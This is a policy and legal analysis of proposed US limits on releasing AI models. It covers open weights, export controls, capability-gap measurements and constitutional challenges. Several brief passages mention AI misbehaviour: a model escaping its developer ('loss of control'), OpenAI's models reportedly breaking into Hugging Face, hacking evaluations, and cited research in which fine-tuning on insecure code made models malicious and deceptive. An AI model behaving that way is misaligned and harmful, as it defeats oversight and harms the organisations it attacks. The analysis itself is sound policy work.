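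An open-weight developer could comply with most of the bill much as a closed developer would, for example by publishing a report, following a safety framework and hiring an auditor. The framework has to explain how the company protects its weights only if they are "nonpublic", so the drafters evidently expected some developers to publish theirs.

The emergency power is harder to apply. If the secretary of commerce suspended a model after publication, the developer could delete its own copies and do little else. A court would probably not fine it $10 million a day for copies it could not recall, but the bill should rule this out explicitly. The bill should also clarify the duty to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours. The drafters presumably meant a model that escapes its developer, but publishing weights is also a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

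The compute threshold may exempt most open developers anyway. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24. Newer models may be larger, but a developer could have published either of these without any duties under the bill.

Public summaries of the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft do not appear to include their definitions of release. If the MONITOR Act's definition includes publishing model weights, an open developer could comply by getting approval first. But after publication, the regulator could not usefully revoke the approval or require the developer to monitor users, so a careful regulator would demand stronger evidence of safety than for a hosted model.

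An open developer could also submit to the testing in the SAFE AI Act draft, because it happens before internal use or release. The draft's liability rule would be a bigger problem. A company that hosts its model can watch for unintended attacks on outsiders and stop them. An open developer might have to pay for an attack by a copy that a stranger had altered, unless the final text made the stranger responsible.

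The AI Kill Switch Act would be the hardest proposal to reconcile with open release, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies of a model once its weights are published. For the most powerful systems, the Act would effectively ban publishing the weights.

### What export law allows

The Commerce Department's export regulations generally do not cover published software or technology. Posting something on a public website, with no restrictions on sharing it further, counts as publishing it. A foreigner who downloads an American open-weight model therefore normally needs no license.

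The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce later said it would rescind, kept this exclusion for open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was sensible, since restricting a closed model achieves little when a better one is free to download.

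Commerce has a better chance of stopping a release before publication. Weights on a company's own servers are still unpublished, so Lutnick could send the company the kind of letter he sent Anthropic in June. The company could argue that posting the weights takes them outside the regulations. No court appears to have decided this question for model weights. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce now treats AI models themselves as controlled technology, the June order could become a precedent for many other developers.

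Commerce could also change its definition of published material, as it did in a 2020 rule on 3-D printed guns. That rule keeps certain printable files under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for AI would give developers clearer notice than a private letter, but both the rule and the letter would face free-speech objections like those in the encryption cases.

A license requirement would also mean that an open model was no longer open to everyone. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are. Approved users could still leak the model's files.

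As of early December 2026, no federal law clearly lets officials stop an American company from publishing a model in the United States. Officials can ask the company to wait, or try to stop it with an export-control letter, though the legal basis for doing so is doubtful.

The government has somewhat more power over Chinese models entering the country. Commerce could use its rules on foreign technology in supply chains to bar American cloud companies from hosting a particular model. It has also considered using the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself make it illegal to download a model file it had already published.

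*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not listed any Chinese open-model company over the copying of American models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House prefers bans on specific models. Such a ban would probably work on banks and cloud companies, which have lawyers and regulators to worry about, but it would do much less to stop a hacker from running a copy on their own server.

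### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model that an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. The result depends heavily on which skills they test.

UK AISI gave several models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

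Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that American government testers found a larger gap in general ability for another leading Chinese model.

| Evaluator | Date | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
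| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so its figures show open models catching up. The table as a whole shows no clear trend because the evaluators used different tests. All these figures also exclude unreleased models, so the gap between open models and the best existing ones is probably larger.

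A single test can be misleading, as Kimi K3's results show. In July it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that covered only front-end coding, the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at hacking, the only skill the June executive order asks officials to test.

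China's lead among open models is clearer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote in September that most of the capable ones were Chinese. In Epoch AI's May data, at least nine Chinese open models scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Chinese companies made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025, according to longform.social's summary of the paper *Two Loops*. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one user can download a model many times and another can serve thousands of people from a single copy.

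### Whether American limits push users to Chinese models

Many opponents of release limits argue that customers will switch to Chinese models if they have to wait for American ones. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that startups in the United States and Europe are moving to Chinese models, and that Kimi K3 costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Chinese models already dominated the download rankings in late 2025, months before the government first restricted an American model. Low prices and the freedom to run a model privately probably explain most of the shift.

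The length of the delay also matters. If a 30-day review held back every new American model, open models that now trail by four months would trail by three. American companies would still have the better product overall, though not for every task. If the review took ten months, as the FDA's can, open models would be about six months ahead. This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their current pace, but those that train on the answers of American models might slow down because they would have to wait for the new models too.

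The June shutdown of Anthropic's models was different because customers lost access without warning to products they were already using. A company that depends on an AI model may well accept a weaker one that nobody can switch off. The argument about foreign competition is therefore a stronger objection to unpredictable orders than to a short review with a fixed deadline.

The argument is most convincing against limits on American open models. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers may not be able to replace an open model with a hosted one. If American developers stopped publishing open models, the hospital would probably choose a Chinese one. Just Security argues that ending American open development would shift the spread of open AI toward China without slowing Chinese progress. The Chinese lead in the rankings supports this. The Manhattan Institute's *An American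 Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite policy, a legal safe harbor for open weights.

China could also restrict its own models. Uren reported that Beijing was considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights. Such limits would not affect copies people already had, but could keep those people from getting later versions.

### Does the exemption defeat the limit?

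Restricting a model achieves very little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. Open models are generally not yet as capable at hacking as the best closed models. They were six to seven months behind in October, so restricting the best closed model gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems. If the gap had stayed constant, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview's April abilities by October or November. UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make the same jump in ability.

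Weaker models can already do serious damage. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, which lets attackers work out what it repairs. In October Epoch AI reported that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A limit on closed models would not cover GLM-5.3, and neither would a rule that applied only to American open models.

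The exemption does create a loophole for American developers. A company whose model is dangerous enough to require review could avoid it by publishing the weights, which is the riskier way to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this with their best models, because they would be giving away their main source of revenue. Nvidia has less to lose, since a free model can increase demand for its chips. No American open model seems close enough to the frontier for this to matter much, but the government should close the loophole before one gets that close.

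Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This is reasonable, because the government can test a model before publication without controlling it afterward. But the reviewers would need the power to delay publication. Otherwise a developer could publish a model after they had found a serious danger in it, and published weights cannot be recalled.

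### Open release as a check on concentration

If only three companies have the best models, they can raise prices, change their terms or refuse to serve a customer. Published weights weaken that power because many companies can host the same model and compete on price. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model performed worse on that test, but many customers do not need the best model.

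Open models also help researchers, who need the weights for some safety work. Cybersecurity defenders can use open models without a company's permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The companies that signed the July statement made many of these arguments, but most had business reasons to support open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many of the signers also want to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined only after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. It also has a business interest, since free models compete with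 its products. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar appeal by the Business Software Alliance, which pointed to lower AI costs across industries.

Releasing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to train one, so users still depend on a few developers to pay for the next version. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in July that open models discourage investment in frontier development. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that he misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended keeping a mix of open and closed models. Ball's concern is plausible for the most expensive models, because a developer that gives its weights away must recover the cost of training some other way,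 but so far Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models.

The main objection is that these benefits justify openness only below some level of danger. Lower prices are a good reason to publish a model that writes websites, but they would not make up for the harm done by a model that helped a terrorist start an epidemic. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes the same tools can stop millions of attacks. He is more likely to be right about software flaws, which engineers can patch, than about biological weapons, for which there may be no quick defense.

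The signers of the July statement partly accepted this objection by acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. One compromise would be to host a powerful model first and release its weights after defenders have had several months to prepare. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, officials might have to forbid the release for much longer.

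They could also compare a new model with the best one already available, as the January 2025 export rule did. An American company could then publish any model no more dangerous than an existing open one. This would avoid pointless restrictions, but it would let the least cautious developer in the world set the standard. If a Chinese company published a model that could help design a pathogen, American companies could publish equally dangerous ones, and each new model might be easier to use than the last.

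## The encryption cases and the constitutional limits on a release license

In the 1990s, the United States required a license to publish encryption software, and two professors sued under the First Amendment. Opponents of AI release limits often cite their cases as proof that code is speech and that the government cannot require a license to publish it. The cases support part of that claim, but the best-known ruling was in effect for less than five months.

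### The license that Bernstein and Junger challenged

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program named Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the text that programmers write and that software converts into the object code a computer runs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" it, even as a paper. The department dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

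In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. The department's rules treated posting a program online as an export unless the author kept foreigners from reaching it. An author could print source code in a book without a license but needed one to put the same text on a floppy disk.

Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it is also useful. It objected to the license because officials could refuse one on vague national security grounds,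 could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and never had to defend a refusal in court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without ruling on the license itself, because the Commerce Department had just relaxed its rules.

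### Why the precedent is weaker than it sounds

On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear Bernstein's case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never produced a decision, because Commerce changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post most public source code after simply notifying the government. A trial judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the 1997 trial court decision the leading case on encryption, but a trial court's decision does not bind other judges either.

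The panel's ruling was also narrow. The judges wrote that much software surely isn't expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part, whereas a downloaded frontier model is ready to use.

*Junger* is still binding law in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but only on the point that source code is protected. Courts elsewhere have often accepted that code can be speech and still upheld restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind the order was aimed at what the program did.

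### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."

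In 1979, a federal judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. It would have the same problem if it tried to block the release of a model whose weights were already online.

Courts are somewhat more tolerant of licensing systems with strong procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for a theater owner who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court set out three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must be able to rule promptly.

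The justices have since relaxed these requirements for some licenses. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three of them reasoned that the city need not start the lawsuit when it refuses a business license, because a business with money at stake will sue. That may not hold for AI developers, since Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in June and chose to negotiate. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system unrelated to the content of speech needs only clear standards and effective court review.

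| Restriction | Time limit | Court review | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s encryption license | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | None under the rules | Applicant |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | None | Very limited | Anthropic, by applying for a license |
| Emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Full review only after a final order | Secretary of commerce |
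| Anthropic's October draft | None needed, since the model normally stays on sale | Before any order | Commerce Department |

The June order would do about as badly under *Freedman* as the encryption license did. The FRONTIER Act would do much better, although 45 days is a long time to wait for full review if a model counts as speech. A license under the MONITOR Act would probably need a firm deadline and a quick route to court.

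Informal requests can also be prior restraints. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court found that it was running an unconstitutional system of censorship. If OpenAI could show that officials backed their June request with a threat, it could make a similar argument, but a court would rule on the question only if someone sued.

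### Levels of scrutiny and the TikTok case

Judges review a restriction on speech more or less strictly depending on what it targets. They apply strict scrutiny to restrictions based on topic or message. The government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary, and most such laws fail this test. A content-neutral restriction gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and a reasonably close fit between the restriction and that reason. If a rule does not restrict speech, almost any sensible purpose is enough.

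In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern, that China would collect data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to the videos' content. They also deferred to the government's predictions without requiring proof that China had already misused the data.

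The ruling should help a release law that aims to stop hacking. Judges would probably accept the risk that a model could help attack a hospital without requiring that such an attack had already happened. But the government had also worried that China might manipulate which videos people saw, and the Court avoided relying on that reason, which was more closely tied to the content of speech. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. Congress had passed a specific law about a company under a foreign adversary's control, so a private letter from Commerce to an American developer would have much weaker legal support.

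### Are model weights speech?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the litigation risks of requiring government approval before a model's release. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights. Engineers discuss algorithms, but people don't read a model's trillion weights to learn what someone thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine. They say the Ninth Circuit panel denied protection to object code, but the judges expressly left that question open.

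A better precedent for their view is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which involved software that told customers when to trade currency futures. The appeals court held that the instructions were not protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically.

The strongest argument on the other side is that people can communicate through a file they cannot read directly. An electronic book is also a string of numbers that needs a machine to display it, and Congress could not license books by regulating the files. The Sixth Circuit similarly noted that most people cannot read a musical score, but musicians use one to communicate. Developers choose what a model learns and how it answers, and researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings.

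This argument is convincing for a researcher who posts a small model to demonstrate a discovery. It is weaker for a company that publishes a huge model as a product, because most users want the model's abilities rather than a message from its developer. A court might protect the researcher without striking down the whole law. It might also follow the Supreme Court's approach in the TikTok case by assuming that the weights are speech and then deciding whether the government's reason for the law is good enough.

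### Is running a hosted model speech?

A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the answers as the speech of the person using the model, even if the model itself has no rights. Readers also have rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

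The law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, partly because nobody intends to say them. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' free-speech rights. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's outputs are protected speech.

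A hosted model can also act, for example by breaking into a company's network. The break-in isn't expression, and a rule against it resembles a rule about burglary tools. But the same model also writes essays and answers questions about politics, and an order that switches it off stops all of these uses, as happened to Fable 5 in June. If the service is speech, an order to block only the hacking function would be much easier to defend than a full shutdown.

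### Is a rule about dangerous abilities a rule about content?

Whether a licensing rule depends on what a model writes varies with the ability being tested. Testers can measure hacking by whether a model gets into a practice network, regardless of what it writes along the way. They usually measure biological risk by asking the model questions and reading its answers, so a rule based on that test depends on the topic. Mark and Scher accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny to such a rule.

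They think the rule could still survive, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Congress had made it a crime to give training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, and the Supreme Court upheld the law even against people who wanted to teach the groups to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. The government did not have to show that a particular lesson would lead to an attack. Instructions for making a pathogen seem much more dangerous than those lessons.

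But the comparison has limits, because that law covered help given to, or coordinated with, particular foreign groups, while a release license would affect ordinary customers with no connection to terrorism. The Court also noted that people could still speak independently in the groups' favor.

Mark and Scher also discuss a more troubling objection, that forcing a developer to make a model safer may change what it says about other subjects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also strengthen some political biases. An official might therefore change a model's political answers by accident, or deliberately under the pretext of safety. The Center for American Progress already fears secret demands of this kind.

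Mark and Scher reply that the purpose of the tests is to prevent dangerous conduct. That argument may satisfy a court if the law limits officials to published tests for weapons and hacking. It would be much less persuasive if officials could refuse any model they considered unsafe, since nobody outside the government could tell a safety objection from a political one.

### Due process when officials decide company by company

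The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedures before the federal government takes away someone's property or liberty. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing on that question before suspending the license.

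In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten without first giving its owner a hearing. A model that is helping criminals hack hospitals is reasonably comparable, so a short emergency order followed by a quick hearing would probably be lawful.

A developer applying for its first license has a weaker due process claim than one whose product is already on sale. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), due process protects a benefit only if a person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of getting it. If officials may refuse a license for almost any reason, an applicant arguably has no such claim. But the judges in *Bernstein* found that much discretion unacceptable in a license for speech, so Congress can't safely avoid due process claims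 by making the law vague.

Companies can also complain of unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, although it asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. But the government wins such cases if it has any rational reason for the difference, and it could easily point to one developer's weaker safeguards.

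A law that listed the permitted or forbidden companies by name would raise another problem, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named party without a trial. But naming a company isn't automatically punishment. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected this objection to a ban on Kaspersky software in government computers, and in 2024 it rejected the same objection to the TikTok law.

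### Retaliation and Anthropic's case against the Defense Department

When officials have a grudge against a company, retaliation is the greater danger. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that to win a First Amendment retaliation case, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government caused it real harm, and that the speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the harm.

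Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how hard this is to settle, even with unusually good evidence. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide them without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing business with it.

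Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it a fair process. Officials had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models inside military systems, but they later backed away from this. They also conceded that its technology was no riskier than other companies' models. Their remaining reason was that they did not trust Anthropic, partly because it had criticized them in the press. Lin doubted that they feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating a contract with the company after blacklisting it.

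In the other case, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on September 25, upholding the exclusion of Anthropic's models from the department's systems by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports.

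On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

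The Washington ruling matters for release limits because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would send disputes to the federal trial court there, which must follow the appeals court's decisions. If a developer challenged a blocked release, the government could argue that the court should give it the same deference on national security. The developer could reply that the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and that the government has far less freedom to decide what the public may use.

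Lin also had evidence that a future company might not be able to produce. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in public, and the court had the company's emails with the Pentagon. A more careful official could delay a critic's model and cite an inconclusive safety test as the reason. If the test and its results were secret, the developer would find it very hard to show that a competitor had been treated better.

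### Major questions and vague statutes

If Congress does not pass a release law, an agency that wants to control releases has to rely on an older statute, which has become harder since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it has been consistent, but Commerce's older opinions on cloud software would weaken its argument for controlling releases.

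*Loper Bright* would help challengers less against another order like the one in June, because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act. The decision would matter much more if an agency tried to create a release license under an ordinary regulatory law.

Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity production away from coal. Mark and Scher are certain the doctrine would apply to a general license for AI models, and they conclude that Congress must act. They are probably right, but it is less certain that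 the doctrine would apply to a temporary order against one model, because an agency could present the order as an ordinary use of an existing power.

It is unclear how strictly the major questions doctrine limits laws about foreign threats, the laws officials would most likely use against a model. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

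### Writing a release law that could survive

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating plainly that an agency may stop a model's release and defining which models and dangers the power covers. The law should focus on what a model can do, such as breaking into a network, and exempt research papers and ordinary source code. A test for help with biological weapons would still involve content, so Congress should limit it to serious help that people cannot easily get elsewhere.

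The law should also assume that a court may treat models as speech, as Mark and Scher recommend. It should therefore set a short deadline for each decision, provide quick access to a judge and place the burden of proof on the government. The government could issue an emergency order before a hearing if the hearing followed within days. These safeguards would slow the government somewhat, but without them a judge could throw out an order and leave the public unprotected.

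To guard against favoritism and retaliation, officials should publish their criteria, give written reasons and apply the same tests to equally capable models. Career testers could record their results before any political appointee saw them. A developer denied a license could then compare its results with those of a rival whose model was approved.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from the public comment process so it can keep up with the technology. An exemption for urgent changes to secret tests makes sense. A complete exemption would be riskier, because the comment process would help the agency show that its rules were not arbitrary and let small developers object before the rules applied to them.

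Congress should write separate provisions for hosted models, published weights and source code. In *Bernstein*, the government asked the judges to strike down only the rules on source code and keep those on other encryption products. The judges refused to rewrite the rules because they were so intertwined, and upheld an order against the whole set. With separate provisions, the government could lose a case about published weights and still keep its power over hosted models.
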